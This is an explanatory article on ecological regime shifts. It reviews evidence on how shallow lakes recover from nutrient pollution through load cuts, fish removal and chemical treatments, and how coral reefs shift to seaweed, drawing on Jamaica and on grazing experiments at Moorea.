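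Recovery could take much longer in deeper lakes. In the simulations of Lake Mendota that Hinterthuer describes, most measures of water quality lagged behind the phosphorus cuts for the first 40 to 50 years. Hanson attributes this partly to phosphorus in soils and mud and partly to "ecosystem memory", the organisms that built up when the lake was rich in nutrients and that keep using what remains. The longest record in the 35-lake synthesis covered 35 years, which is too short to test for a lag of that length.

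Lower phosphorus did not always bring back plants. Of the 15 lakes in the synthesis where the change could be assessed, eight had gained underwater plants, four showed no change and three had lost some. Seeds may have been scarce, or birds may have eaten the young shoots. Fish changed more readily than many ecologists expected. Catches fell in 82% of the lakes with data, the share of predatory fish usually rose, and major changes often came within ten years without anyone removing fish. Lake Veluwe was again an exception, as its bream stayed abundant for about 14 years after the phosphorus load was cut, until fishing removed them.

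### Clear in spring, murky in August

Few of those 35 lakes bear directly on reversing a regime shift. Hilt and colleagues re-examined the 22 shallow ones and found only two, Müggelsee and Lake Veluwe, that had been murky before the cut and then gained plants. They searched for more cases in Germany, the Netherlands, Denmark, Sweden and Britain, and gathered 21 murky lakes where people had cut the nutrient load without treating the lake itself.

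Many of these lakes passed through an intermediate stage. The typical (median) lake in each stage looked like this:

| Stage | Phosphorus in spring (mg per litre) | Phosphorus in summer (mg per litre) | Secchi depth in spring (m) | Secchi depth in summer (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murky | 0.163 | 0.244 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Intermediate | 0.094 | 0.206 | 1.11 | 0.60 |
| Clear | 0.051 | 0.049 | 2.17 | 1.12 |

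In the intermediate stage, spring phosphorus is near the level where stoneworts returned to Lake Veluwe, while summer phosphorus has hardly fallen. The samples are small, and the clarity of the intermediate lakes did not differ significantly from that of either neighbouring stage. The stage is still convincing because the same pattern appeared in lake after lake and in the team's version of the PCLake model.

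A few pondweeds can survive this seasonal pattern. Fennel pondweed, the most common, sprouts early from starchy tubers, grows in very shallow water and finishes its life cycle by early summer, before the algae bloom. But these plants are gone by July, too early to keep the water clear in August, and they tend to cover too little of the bed. Hilt and colleagues cite a finding that plants must cover about 20% of a lake before they markedly reduce its algae, and in the intermediate stage they often grow no deeper than about a metre.

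Müggelsee, a lake of 7 square kilometres in Berlin, spent about two decades in this stage. It averages almost 5 metres deep, which is deep for a shallow lake. Better sewage treatment in its catchment began to take effect in 1989. By 1990 the water was clear in spring, and pondweed spread from the few stands that had survived along the shore. Genetic tests showed that most of the newer stands had grown from the old ones by creeping roots. Even so, plants covered only about 5% of the lake until 2013. Phosphorus helps to explain the delay. In the 35-lake data, Müggelsee's summer concentration had fallen only from 0.162 to 0.149 milligrams per litre after 15 years.

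Quagga mussels invaded Müggelsee around 2013. They are relatives of the zebra mussel that can live on soft mud, so they can cover far more of a lake bed. Plants have since spread to about 25% of the lake, and Hilt and colleagues list it as clear from 2014. We can't tell from this record whether the lake was about to clear anyway.

Plant cover does not fully explain recovery either. At Dümmer, a very shallow German lake, the authorities cut the phosphorus from sewage works by 95%. Plants came back in 2011 and now cover 25 to 50% of the lake, above the 20% mark, but blue-green algae still bloom there in summer. Lake Eemmeer, in the same Dutch chain as Lake Veluwe, had enough quagga mussels in 2013 to filter its whole volume about five times a day, but it had still not reached the clear state by 2018.

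### Steinhuder Meer's relapse

Only one of the 21 lakes is recorded as having returned to a murky state. Steinhuder Meer, in northern Germany, is about the size of Lake Veluwe and slightly shallower. It had no underwater plants from 1960 to 1998. Sewage treatment improved, plants returned around 1999, and waterweed and then pondweeds grew for several years. By 2009 the lake was murky again.

Steinhuder Meer's recovery looked odd from the beginning because it involved waterweed, which is typical of lakes where people have removed the fish and rare in lakes recovering from a nutrient cut alone. Fish had become much scarcer in the lake, and local authorities attributed this to cormorants. The birds probably had the same effect as deliberate fish removal (biomanipulation). If so, they pushed the lake into a clear state that its nutrient load could not yet support, and the models would predict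 the relapse. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on one lake where nobody controlled the number of cormorants.

### How many lakes became clear

Six of the 21 lakes reached a stable clear state. That proportion is easy to misread in both directions.

The load cuts probably don't account for the clear water in all six lakes. In Lake Wolderwijd, clear water came after managers removed fish. Mussels may have contributed in Müggelsee, the bream fishery in Lake Veluwe, and changes in the fish in Galenbecker See. That leaves two lakes in which clear water followed a load cut with no other known change. Hilt and colleagues call it "questionable" whether load cuts alone produced the low phosphorus found in the clear lakes.

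The survey is also not a fair sample. The researchers chose lakes known to their own network where restoration had led to at least partial recovery, rather than trying to review every case. Lakes that stayed murky after a load cut are therefore mostly missing, which makes restoration look more successful than it is. On the other hand, many of the 21 lakes were still in the intermediate stage when the survey ended. If Müggelsee and Lake Veluwe are a guide, some of those could turn clear after 20 years, and a count made in 2018 would have missed them.

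Lake Shaokatan, in farming country in Minnesota, is a more encouraging case. Perleberg, Anderson and Streitz (2023) report in *The recovery of a shallow lake within an agricultural landscape of Minnesota* that work on the lake and its catchment brought summer phosphorus down to the regional standard of 0.09 milligrams per litre. The lake flipped to clear water, and the share of sampling points with plants rose from under 20% to about 90%. The change had lasted at least seven years, and the state took the lake off its list of impaired waters. Boaters were less pleased because dense plants get in their way, and lake users are still weighing the old lake against the new one.

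### A quicker recovery in a river

The fastest large recovery in these records took place in the Upper Mississippi. Its underwater plants collapsed in the late 1980s, probably because of drought, eroding islands and heavy loads of nutrients and sediment. *Water Quality Improvements and Hydrogeomorphic Change Over 20 Years* (Larson, Jones and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 30,000 plant surveys made between 1998 and 2019 along 400 kilometres of the river. The reach that improved most changed in less than a decade. Phosphorus fell by 20%, algae by 70% and suspended sediment by 80%, while underwater plants spread and the free-floating kinds that had dominated the polluted water almost disappeared.

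As in Lake Veluwe, mud may have mattered more than phosphorus, since the percentage fall in suspended sediment was four times as large. Upgraded city sewage works, less soil washing off farmland, and a federal programme to rebuild islands that break the waves also helped the river. Years of higher flow flooded more low ground, which created new, unplanned shallow habitat. In the team's statistical model, better water quality accounted for about 25 to 40% of the change in the plant community over time.

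The recovery is partial. Nitrogen rose by 8% over the period, and most plant species were scarce or missing where it was high. Larson and colleagues point out that there is no record of the river's original vegetation to compare with, and they doubt that the damage is fully reversible. The speed of the river's recovery may not apply to lakes, because a river constantly renews its water and the study did not test whether this one ever had two stable states.

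### What one lake can prove

Lake Veluwe has the best record of its kind, so it is a good case for examining the limits of such records. Ecologists look for several hints of alternative stable states in field data: abrupt changes, different behaviour at the same nutrient level, shifts set off by a disturbance, and hysteresis. Ibelings and colleagues found all of them in Lake Veluwe. At a given phosphorus concentration, for example, the lake was significantly murkier after 1979 than before. They still concluded that field data alone could not demonstrate cause and effect, and there are at least four reasons to agree.

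Several changes overlapped, which makes it hard to tell why the stoneworts spread. In the mid-1990s the bream declined and the mussels came back, and the stoneworts had been building up a store of spores in the lake bed for several years. In 1996 and 1997, when the stoneworts spread fastest, nitrogen also fell below about 1.2 milligrams per litre, which had been suggested as a possible limit for plants. Any one of these changes could have been decisive, or none may have been enough on its own. The team thinks the stoneworts would have struggled to reach the deepest water among so many bream, but admits that nobody knows what would have happened without the fishing.

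Part of the loop may also be a lag in the plants' recovery. If plants take ten years to spread once conditions suit them, while phosphorus keeps falling, they will seem to need a much lower concentration than they do. Separating this lag from a real gap between the thresholds would have required holding phosphorus steady between them and waiting. In Lake Veluwe, phosphorus continued to fall, from just under 0.10 around 1990 to about 0.05 by the end of the decade.

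The phosphorus concentration is also a doubtful measure of pressure. People control the load, which is the amount of phosphorus entering the lake, but the concentration also depends on what lives there, because plants and mussels take phosphorus out of the water. The clear lakes in the table above have about 0.05 milligrams per litre, perhaps partly because clear lakes have more plants to take it up. A town that treats this figure as the target it must reach before plants will return may be aiming lower than necessary.

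Experts can disagree on when a shift took place. Ibelings and colleagues date Lake Veluwe's murky phase from 1971 to 1985. Hilt and colleagues limit it to 1975 and 1976, presumably because they gave more weight to scattered pondweeds, and start the intermediate stage in 1977. By the second set of dates, the lake began to improve two years before the large cut in nutrient load that supposedly set off its recovery.

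Comparing neighbouring lakes reduces some of this uncertainty. Lake Wolderwijd had much the same history as Lake Veluwe, and its stoneworts spread after managers removed fish from 1990, a few years before the fishing in Lake Veluwe. The two lakes cleared at different dates, each after its fish stock fell, which is better evidence for the role of fish than one lake could provide. Surveys of hundreds of lakes are needed to determine whether hysteresis is common.

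In September 2023 Fu and colleagues filled bottles with water from Lake Wuli, added nitrogen, phosphorus, both or neither, and floated them just under the surface for six days. Chlorophyll ended at 27 micrograms per litre with nothing added, about 40 with nitrogen and 44 with phosphorus, and 114 with both. So in summer the supply of both nutrients limited the growth of algae. Two decades of measurements had suggested this but could not establish it. Conditions in the bottles differed from those in the lake, because the team had strained out the larger animals that eat algae and the water sat in bright light. This may be why the algae more than doubled even in the untreated bottles.

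Researchers can also measure the suspected cause of a delay directly. Carstensen (2025) describes the same puzzle in Danish coastal waters, where nitrogen inputs fell by more than half but the ecosystems responded only weakly. Possible explanations include hysteresis, a changing climate, and nutrients and organic matter left in the seabed. Scientists sampled seabed carbon, nitrogen and phosphorus in 14 estuaries and coastal areas around 2000 and again around 2020. A shrinking store of these nutrients and organic matter points to a lag. If the store had run down and the water were still murky, managers would have to look for something else keeping it murky, such as fish, loose mud or a second stable state.

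## Lakes where people intervened directly: fish removal and other treatments

If a lake stays murky after its nutrient load falls, fish are the easiest possible cause to test, because people can remove them. Managers in Denmark and the Netherlands have removed fish from dozens of lakes since the 1980s. Others have dredged the mud, bound its phosphorus with clay or aluminium, or replanted the lake bed. Each is a one-off intervention meant to move a lake into the clear state without waiting for the load to fall to the return threshold.

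### How removing fish clears a lake

Biomanipulation usually targets roach, which eat zooplankton, and bream, which dig in the lake bed for food. *Repeated Fish Removal to Restore Lakes* (Søndergaard, Lauridsen and colleagues, 2017) describes how crews caught both in Lake Væng, a 16-hectare lake in Denmark, with nets, traps, trawls and electric fishing gear. The crews put back pike and large perch because these eat other fish. Roach made up 98% of the catch by number, but the few bream made up 62% of its weight.

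Removing roach allows *Daphnia* to graze down the algae, and removing bream lets the mud settle. In Lake Væng the water cleared within one or two years, and plants spread from almost nothing to nearly the whole lake within two or three. Once plants are that dense, fish removal can in principle stop.

Removing fish also changes the ones that remain. The average perch in Lake Væng weighed 5 to 16 grams in the murky years before 2009 and 27 to 82 grams after crews had thinned the fish for a second time, and more perch could grow large enough to eat young roach. But the surviving roach also have more food and breed successfully in most years, so a lake can soon fill with small fish again.

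### How many fish to take

One rule of thumb among managers is to cut the stock of plankton-eating and bottom-feeding fish by 75 to 80% within a few years. Another is to remove more than 200 kilograms per hectare within three years.

One formula for shallow temperate lakes sets the yearly catch, in kilograms per hectare, at 6.9 × P^0.52, where P is the phosphorus in the water in micrograms per litre. At 100 micrograms (0.1 milligrams), that is 76 kilograms a year, or 227 over three years. At 200 micrograms, it is 108 a year. The 200-kilogram rule therefore suits a lake with about 80 micrograms and is too low for one with more phosphorus. In the models too, a murky lake with a higher nutrient load needs a bigger push to become clear.

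Danish researchers tested the 200-kilogram rule by comparing 36 lakes. In nine of them, crews had removed less than 200 kilograms of fish per hectare in three years, and the only clear improvement was a drop in algae in the first year. In the other 27, the average catch was 410 kilograms per hectare. Algae and suspended matter in those lakes typically fell to 50–70% of their former level, and the water became almost twice as clear. The researchers chose the 200-kilogram cutoff somewhat arbitrarily, so the comparison suggests that heavy fishing works better than light fishing but doesn't show that 200 kilograms is a threshold.

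Results from Lake Væng suggest that the rules for fish removal are only approximate. Crews removed 250 kilograms per hectare from 1986 to 1988, but probably only 50 to 70% of the target fish. In 2007 they removed 175 kilograms per hectare, below the recommended amount, and the lake cleared just as well. Lake Veluwe's bream fishery took only about 30 kilograms per hectare a year, though a sustained cut in phosphorus inputs had already lowered concentrations there.

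Stocking a lake with pike or other predators doesn't seem to help, though it would be less work than netting. Bernes and colleagues (2015), in *What is the influence of a reduction of planktivorous and benthivorous fish*, reviewed 26 cases where managers only added predators and found no significant change in clarity or algae. One likely reason is that these predators hunt by sight, which is harder in murky water.

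### What happened across many lakes

*Lake restoration* (Søndergaard, Jeppesen and colleagues, 2007) gathered results from more than 70 restoration projects in Denmark and the Netherlands, most of them in shallow lakes. In more than half of the fish removals, the water became clearer and chlorophyll, the usual measure of algae, fell to less than half its former level within a few years. The gains peaked four to six years after the fishing began. Only a few lakes had records long enough to show what happened later, and most of those were murky again within ten years. The most likely causes were nutrient loads that were still too high, phosphorus released from the mud, and plants that never became firmly established.

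Some of the early gains might have happened without fish removal, because Danish lakes in general were improving. In ten untreated lakes, phosphorus fell by about 3% a year, or about a quarter over a decade. The comparison of 36 lakes subtracted this trend and still showed gains, which were statistically significant for six to eight years in most measures. After about ten years, algae and nutrients moved back towards their old levels.

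The water stayed clear for longer than algae stayed low. The researchers borrowed survival analysis from medicine and counted a lake as "surviving" until its summer average returned to where it had been before the fishing. Estimated survival was above 90% after ten years for water clarity and suspended matter, but about 10% after five years for chlorophyll. The method is strict, since a single bad summer counts as failure, and the margins of error are wide. Changes in the fish may explain the difference. Bream stayed scarce by weight, so the mud stayed down, but roach came back and ate the *Daphnia* that feed on algae. A manager who measures only clarity could therefore miss the start of a relapse.

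The most systematic review, by Bernes and colleagues, screened more than 14,500 articles and included 128 interventions in 123 lakes, most of them in northern and central Europe. In the first three years after the fishing, a Secchi disc was visible 0.46 metres deeper than before on average, and chlorophyll was 30 micrograms per litre lower. From the fourth year the gains were barely significant or not significant. These results are closer to those of the 2007 review than the apparently faster relapse suggests, because Bernes and colleagues counted from the end of the fishing, which usually takes two to four years, while Søndergaard and colleagues counted from its start.

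The effect seems to fade partly because few teams kept measuring. The later data that do exist probably overstate how well fish removal works. When a lake deteriorated, managers often removed fish again, and the reviewers excluded that lake from then on, so the remaining lakes were those where clear water had lasted. Even among the 13 lakes with long records, six had received further treatment, such as more predators or pumped air. Small, noisy studies also tended to report larger gains than precise ones, which suggests that some failures were never published.

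Algae fell most in the lakes with the most phosphorus, which appears to contradict the models, because a clear state should be hardest to keep there. The contradiction is mostly about timing, since the review measured the first few years and the models describe where a lake eventually settles. The choice of measure may also contribute. Bernes and colleagues measured the drop in micrograms per litre, and a lake with more algae has more to lose. When they used ratios instead, the link between algae and lake type weakened.

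### Two lakes that managers fished out twice

A village discharged its wastewater into Lake Væng from 1964 until the authorities diverted it in 1981. They expected the diversion to cut the phosphorus load from 4 to 1.5 grams per square metre a year, but the lake was still murky five years later. Væng is unusually informative because, as far as anyone knows, its phosphorus load has stayed roughly the same since 1981.

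Crews removed 4 tonnes of fish between autumn 1986 and summer 1988. By 1991 chlorophyll had fallen from 76 to 9 micrograms per litre. In the summer of 1992 the plants, mostly Canadian waterweed, collapsed and the lake was murky for six weeks. *Biomanipulation in the Netherlands*, a review of 15 years of fish removals, attributes this quick recovery to the small number of plankton-eating fish at the time. But fish numbers had begun to climb. Test nets that had caught fewer than 100 fish each after the removal eventually caught 300 to 600. When the plants disappeared again in 1997, the lake turned murky and stayed that way for more than ten years.

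From October 2007 to May 2009, crews removed another 2.8 tonnes of fish, 30% less than before. The lake cleared again on almost the same schedule, and plants covered 64 to 75% of the bed from 2010 to 2015. The lake had now gone from murky to clear twice with no change in its nutrient load. Either it has two stable states, or it has only a murky one and takes about a decade to return to it, as some ecologists argue from surveys of many lakes.

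The fishing also lowered summer phosphorus concentrations from about 0.12 to 0.07 milligrams per litre, with no change in the amount entering the lake. In murky years, Væng's water held 2.3 times as much phosphorus in summer as in the following winter, compared with three-quarters as much in years with many plants. The release of phosphorus from mud in summer, which managers often treat as the cause of a failed recovery, was therefore partly a result of the murky state. Phosphorus that stays in the bed can still be released if the plants fail, and Søndergaard and colleagues expect Væng to turn murky again eventually.

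Managers treated Zwemlust, a 1.5-hectare Dutch lake, more drastically. In 1987 they drained it, removed every fish, and restocked it with pike and rudd. The lake was clear from 1988 to 1996, though the dominant plant changed three times and the water became less clear in the sixth summer. By 1997 it was murky. In 1999 the managers lowered the water and removed the fish again, with similar early results.

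Removing all the fish from Zwemlust, a lake extremely rich in nutrients, kept its water clear for only nine years. Researchers attribute this to the nutrient load, which lets plants dominate only in the first years after a removal, before the fish recover. *Biomanipulation of lake ecosystems* (2002), an overview of the field, says that repeated removals may bring the clear water back each time. In lakes this rich, fish removal therefore has to be repeated, and its cost has to be weighed against that of a deeper cut in nutrients. Results from Væng suggest that later removals take less fishing, although nobody knows whether the lake held fewer fish the second time.

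### Which treated lakes stayed clear

The survey by Hilt and colleagues includes 28 lakes where people had treated the lake itself or where many fish had died naturally. Only four (14%) reached a lasting clear state with varied plant life. At least ten became murky again, and the later history of several others is unknown. That share is lower than the six in 21 that cleared after load cuts, but the groups differ greatly. The typical treated lake covered 18 hectares, against 450 for the others, and many treated lakes had short records.

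| Lake | Area (hectares) | Intervention or event | Clear water | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schollener See, Germany | 95 | Fish kill in a flood, 2002 | 2004 | Murky from 2005 |
| Rangsdorfer See, Germany | 272 | Winter fish kill, 2009–10 | 2010–2011 | Murky from 2012 |
| Schwandter See, Germany | 16.5 | Aluminium sulphate, 2002 | 2003–2010 | Murky from 2011, after carp stocking |
| Cockshoot Broad, England | 5.5 | Isolation from the river, mud removal, repeated fish removal | 1990–2012 | No relapse on record |
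| Ormesby Great Broad, England | 40 | Fish removal, 1995 | 1995–2010 | No relapse on record |
| Loenderveense Plas, Netherlands | 270 | Removal of 95% of the fish, 2004–05 | From 2005 | No relapse on record |
| Wolderwijd, Netherlands | 2,650 | Flushing with low-nutrient water, 1982–89; fish removal from 1990 | From 1992 | No relapse on record |

The two natural fish kills in the table were each followed by one or two years of clear water. Schwandter See had plants over its whole bed before somebody stocked it with carp, and Herrenwieser Weiher, a German pond, relapsed after illegal carp stocking. Neither relapse is much evidence about how stable the lake was on its own.

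Wolderwijd gives the strongest support for combining measures. It is by far the largest of the 28 lakes, which makes it difficult to fish out. Managers had already flushed it with low-nutrient water for most of the 1980s, and it had improved, but the water had not cleared. After they removed fish, stoneworts spread gradually, whereas waterweed and hornwort filled tiny Zwemlust almost at once. Hilt and colleagues conclude that stable clear water with varied plants came only decades after people cut the nutrient load, or when they combined measures.

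In the typical lake that cleared after direct treatment, the summer phosphorus concentration was 0.103 milligrams per litre, about twice the 0.049 found in lakes that cleared after load cuts, yet the water was almost as clear. Direct treatment can evidently produce clear water at nutrient levels where a load cut alone would not. Longer-lasting clarity generally required less than 0.05 milligrams of phosphorus per litre, with exceptions such as Noorddiep, a Dutch lake that stayed clear for at least eight years after a fish removal with about 0.25. It is also unclear whether all four lasting successes combined measures, because the survey mentions only fish removal for Ormesby Great Broad and Loenderveense Plas.

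### Lake Eymir and the water level

A drop in water level can also undo the gains from a fish removal. Lake Eymir, near Ankara in Turkey, received raw sewage until 1995, when a diversion cut its external nutrient load by 88%. *Restoration of Eutrophic Lakes with Fluctuating Water Levels* (Beklioğlu, Bucak and colleagues, 2017) covers the next two decades. Fishermen netted carp and tench in 1998 and 1999, the water became more than twice as clear, and plants became abundant again. Then the water level dropped, partly because of drought and partly because authorities had released too much water to prevent floods. Less water flushed through the lake, nutrients became more concentrated and clarity declined.

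The fishing resumed in late 2005 and went on until 2013. At its peak, crews removed 25 tonnes a year, or roughly 200 kilograms per hectare, but survey nets still caught more fish in 2008 and 2009 than before. The survey had changed its nets in 2007, which makes the comparison less certain. When the water level rose after 2009, phosphorus fell and the water cleared further. Beklioğlu and colleagues had expected the plants to spread again, but this did not happen. High water brings flushing, but it also means light has to pass through more water to reach the bed. In neighbouring Lake Mogan, which is shallower and had no fish removal, plants covered 60% of the bed in 2008, when the water was at its lowest and murkiest.

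The two rounds of fish removal at Eymir took place under different conditions, so it is unclear how much of the later improvement came from fishing and how much from flushing. The lake's history is still evidence against assuming that an intervention that worked once will work again.

### Dredging, binding phosphorus and replanting

Dredging removes the phosphorus that fish removal leaves in the mud, but Bernes and colleagues call it very expensive and far from reliable. Finjasjön in Sweden had a falling nutrient load from the 1970s and was suction-dredged in 1987, but it stayed murky until 1994, two years after managers began removing fish. At Barton Broad in England, mud removal in 1996 followed years of cuts in sewage phosphorus. Plants returned from 2000 but covered only about 12% of the lake.

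Leaving the mud in place and binding its phosphorus chemically sounds cheaper than removing it. *Restoring turbid eutrophic shallow lakes to a clear water state* describes a three-step treatment of an isolated 4-hectare area of Lake Yanglan, in subtropical China. Researchers first removed the fish. They then added polyaluminium chloride, which makes floating particles clump and sink, and a clay containing lanthanum, a metal that binds phosphorus. Finally, they transplanted water plants by hand so that recovery did not depend on old seeds in the mud.

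Liu (2025) reports in *Restoration of eutrophic shallow lakes* that the treatment restored clear water. The clear water may not last, because summer monsoon rain brings in more nutrients just as warm mud is releasing its own. Algae then grow in the water and on the leaves of the new plants, and can shade them out. A larger, 30-hectare trial in the same lake also cleared the water at once, but the large *Daphnia* vanished by early summer, probably because young fish had returned.

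Fish can also undo the combined effect of lanthanum clay and planting. *Benthivorous fish cause a shift from a clear water state* reports that adding crucian carp, a bottom feeder, turned the water murky in tanks that researchers had treated with the clay and planted with a ribbon-leaved water plant. Tanks are simpler than lakes, but the result supports removing the fish first and keeping their numbers down afterwards.

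Some Chinese managers add fish instead of removing them. Silver and bighead carp filter algae out of the water, and they substantially reduced blue-green algae in 37 of 42 experiments, according to a recent review, *Eco-Environmental, Health and Socio-Economic Perspectives on Cyanobacteria and Cyanotoxins*. In Lake Donghu in Wuhan, blooms of *Microcystis*, a common toxic blue-green alga, covered 87% of the water in 2021 and none in 2022, after managers added more carp. However, small algae tend to increase because the carp catch large colonies best. The method suppresses a symptom for as long as the carp remain, and does not aim to restore plants to the lake bed.

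### Stopping an algal bloom early

All of these treatments began after a lake had changed. Pace and colleagues (2017), in *Reversal of a Cyanobacterial Bloom in Response to Early Warnings*, tried to act sooner. They gradually increased the fertiliser they added to a whole experimental lake, imitating runoff from a farm or city, and compared it with two other lakes, one unfertilised and one fertilised continuously.

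The researchers watched for two statistical signs that a lake was close to a threshold. Such a lake recovers more slowly from small disturbances, so its measurements swing more widely (rising variance) and each one more closely resembles the one before it (rising autocorrelation). When the signs passed limits set in advance, the researchers stopped adding fertiliser. According to the University of Virginia, the algae soon declined to about the level in the unfertilised lake, while a large bloom formed in the lake that was still receiving nutrients. The warning came more than two weeks before that bloom.

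This is direct evidence that cutting nutrients early can work without overshoot or fish removal, which fits the model result that a lake is easiest to turn back while it is still in transition. But the team did not test whether the lake would have stayed green if they had waited, so the experiment does not show hysteresis. They could also stop adding fertiliser at once, which is not possible when the phosphorus comes from soil across a catchment.

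Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026) point out in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* that many monitoring programmes measure too rarely or too briefly to detect warning signs, and that a sudden shock can flip an ecosystem with no slowing down beforehand. The same signs can also precede a gradual, easily reversible change. A manager who acts on every warning will sometimes cut nutrients when no flip was coming, though in a lake this mistake does fairly little harm.

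## Coral reefs: field experiments and records of recovery from seaweed

Modellers can start the same simulated lake once clear and once murky, but real lakes have different histories and few are alike. This comparison is easier on coral reefs. In a tropical lagoon, small reefs a few square metres across stand side by side in the same water, some with seaweed and some without. Many of these seaweeds live for less than a year, so an experiment lasting two or three years spans several generations.

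### How seaweed displaces coral

Corals are colonies of small animals that build limestone skeletons. When a storm or a hot summer kills them, a layer of short algae, called turf, soon covers their skeletons. Young corals can settle there as long as fish and sea urchins keep the turf short. If there are too few grazers, large seaweeds take over, and young corals rarely establish themselves among them.

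Several processes help established seaweed persist, including its ability to outgrow the size at which fish eat it. Fish readily eat young *Turbinaria ornata*, a brown seaweed common in the Pacific, but the adults are tough and contain chemicals that deter fish. Most of the young settle within 20 centimetres of the parent, under a canopy that fish avoid, so more of them survive to become inedible adults. Briggs, Adam and colleagues (2018) modelled this process in *Macroalgae size refuge from herbivory promotes alternative stable states on coral reefs*. Their model produced two stable states over a much wider range of grazing than earlier explanations had.

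Seaweed also keeps young corals out. Steneck et al. (2014), in *Experiment mimics fishing on parrotfish*, imitated the fishing of large parrotfish and found that the fast-growing coral *Porites* failed to settle where algae were moderately abundant or more. Another possible loop is dilution. As corals die, the same number of fish have a larger area to graze and may not keep all of it clear of seaweed. On several reefs, however, plant-eating fish multiplied quickly after the corals died and helped the corals return.

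On reefs, the pressure people control is mostly fishing, which removes the grazers. Reef ecologists usually measure grazing, so lower values are worse on their scale, the opposite of a lake's nutrient load. Seaweed takes over when grazing drops below a threshold. If there is hysteresis, grazing must rise above a higher threshold to remove the seaweed.

### Jamaica

The best-known loss of coral to seaweed took place in Jamaica. *Catastrophes, Phase Shifts, and Large-Scale Degradation of a Caribbean Coral Reef* (Hughes, 1994) drew on 17 years of annual surveys. Average coral cover at sites along more than 300 kilometres of coast fell from 52% in the late 1970s to 3% in the early 1990s, while seaweed rose from 4% to 92%. Jamaica is an extreme case, since surveys elsewhere have found few reefs with so much seaweed.

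By the late 1960s, trapping had reduced the weight of fish on the north coast by up to 80%, but the reefs still looked healthy because huge numbers of a long-spined sea urchin, *Diadema antillarum*, grazed the seaweed. The urchins were probably so common because people had caught the fish that ate them or competed with them for food. In 1980 Hurricane Allen smashed the branching corals in shallow water. New corals settled within months, and coral cover rose slowly for three years. In 1983 a disease killed 99% of the urchins, cutting their density from about nine per square metre to 0.09. Seaweed then spread to depths of 40 metres, smothered most of the surviving corals and stopped new ones from settling for the next ten years.

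In 1988 a second hurricane, Gilbert, swept much of the seaweed off the reef, in effect a one-time intervention. The seaweed grew back from the remaining fragments within weeks, long before corals could settle. Lakes relapse similarly when managers remove the fish but leave the nutrient load too high.

Hughes attributed the seaweed blooms to the loss of grazers rather than extra nutrients, because they appeared across the Caribbean immediately after the urchins died, usually far from any source of pollution. One objection in an exchange of letters, *Coral-reef catastrophe* (Hodgson, Ogden and Hughes, 1994), was that the monitoring programme seemed to have left out at least one potentially important cause.

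We can't tell from Jamaica's reefs whether there was hysteresis, because grazing never returned to its earlier level. Fishing continued, and the urchins had not recovered a decade later. The urchins may have a threshold of their own, since they release eggs and sperm into the water and few eggs are fertilised when the adults are far apart. Researchers had to control the grazing themselves to find out whether a reef that has lost its corals needs more grazing to recover than it had before.

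### Moorea: the same grazing, two starting points

The two kinds of reef around Moorea, an island in French Polynesia, respond differently to damage. On the outer slope, coral-eating starfish helped cut coral cover from about 40% to below 5% in the years before 2010. Coral cover then returned to its old level at many sites without seaweed taking over. In the lagoon, some damaged reefs return to coral, while others nearby become covered in the seaweed *Turbinaria* and stay that way.

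In *Experimental support for alternative attractors on coral reefs* (2019), Schmitt, Holbrook and colleagues set up the same experiment in both places. They bolted wire cages about 37 centimetres square to the seabed and cut holes in the mesh to control which fish could enter. The smallest holes, 2.5 centimetres across, prevented nearly all grazing. Other cages had holes of 5, 7.5 or 10 centimetres, and a fifth set had no mesh on the upper part, which allowed natural grazing. The team had used this type of cage before, in *Coral Reef Resilience, Tipping Points and the Strength of Herbivory*, to find out how little grazing would keep seaweed from growing on the outer slope. The new experiment also tested whether grazing could remove seaweed that was already established.

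Each cage held four clay tiles. In some cages all the tiles started with short turf. In the others, the researchers glued rock with living *Turbinaria* to two of the tiles, at the density found on the lagoon's worst-affected reefs. They ran the experiment for one to three years, depending on the site and the starting state, and then weighed the seaweed.

At both sites, removing established seaweed took more grazing than preventing it. On the outer slope, the tiles' starting condition affected the result only at the second-lowest level of grazing. Above that level, seaweed disappeared from all the tiles, so natural grazing there is well above the thresholds for both preventing and removing it. In the lagoon, tiles that started with turf had almost no seaweed above the second-lowest level. At the middle level, tiles that started with *Turbinaria* still had 30% of the amount of seaweed that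 grew with practically no grazing, and at the two highest levels they had 5 to 12%.

The lagoon experiment didn't measure the overshoot because the fish never cleared the tiles completely, even at natural grazing, and the cages could not raise grazing above that level. Schmitt and colleagues conclude that clearing a lagoon reef would take a "disproportionately large (and impractical)" increase in grazing. That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the data, since the threshold lies outside the range they tested. The experiment also had only three cages that started with turf at each grazing level, and a remnant of 5 to 12% is weak evidence that a whole reef can stay covered in seaweed under natural grazing.

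### Clearing whole patch reefs

The second experiment tested this directly on natural lagoon reefs of 1 to 4 square metres covered in *Turbinaria*. Divers left 15 reefs alone. On another 15 they removed the adult seaweeds but left any plant shorter than 3 centimetres, as a heavy swell would. On 30 reefs they imitated a cyclone by removing all the seaweed, using small knives to get the youngest plants and the stubs.

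After 26 months, seaweed again dominated 13 of the 15 partly cleared reefs but only one of the 30 fully cleared reefs, though all the reefs had the same fish and the same water. Most of the 13 had reverted within the first year. The reefs were still in their separate states after 37 months. By then *Turbinaria* had replaced itself at least five times, so the seaweed hadn't persisted just because old plants were slow to die.

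To check whether clearing had made the rock unsuitable for seaweed, they also fenced off a small patch from fish on half of the fully cleared reefs. Seaweed came back inside the fences and grew to about 20 times the weight found on the open rock beside them. Video showed fish taking bites about five times as often on cleared reefs as on seaweed-covered ones. So fish that can't clear a reef of adult *Turbinaria* can keep it clear after people remove the seaweed.

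This resembles the lake models, where a one-off removal lasts only if it reaches a minimum size. In practice, this means removing the young plants too, although they look harmless and take the most work. In a similar experiment in the same lagoons, about five times as many coral larvae settled where divers had removed all the *Turbinaria* as where they had left the young plants.

The experiment ended with cropped turf, which corals can colonise, not with coral itself. Adult *Turbinaria* also declined by about a third across the whole site during the last six months before levelling off, for unknown reasons. Although their divers repaired 29 of 30 reefs, Schmitt and colleagues recommend preventing the shift rather than repairing it, because repair on this scale requires a diver to go over every square metre with a knife. In a later paper, *Evaluating the precariousness of coral recovery* (2022),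 the team points out that seaweed usually colonises much faster than coral. The recovery of a cleared reef therefore depends for years on how far grazing stays above the level at which fish can no longer control the seaweed.

### The fish that cleared the seaweed

Some fish crop turf and the seaweed seedlings in it, while others, called browsers, bite pieces off grown seaweed. A reef with many turf-cropping fish but few browsers may resist seaweed well but be unable to get rid of it once it has grown.

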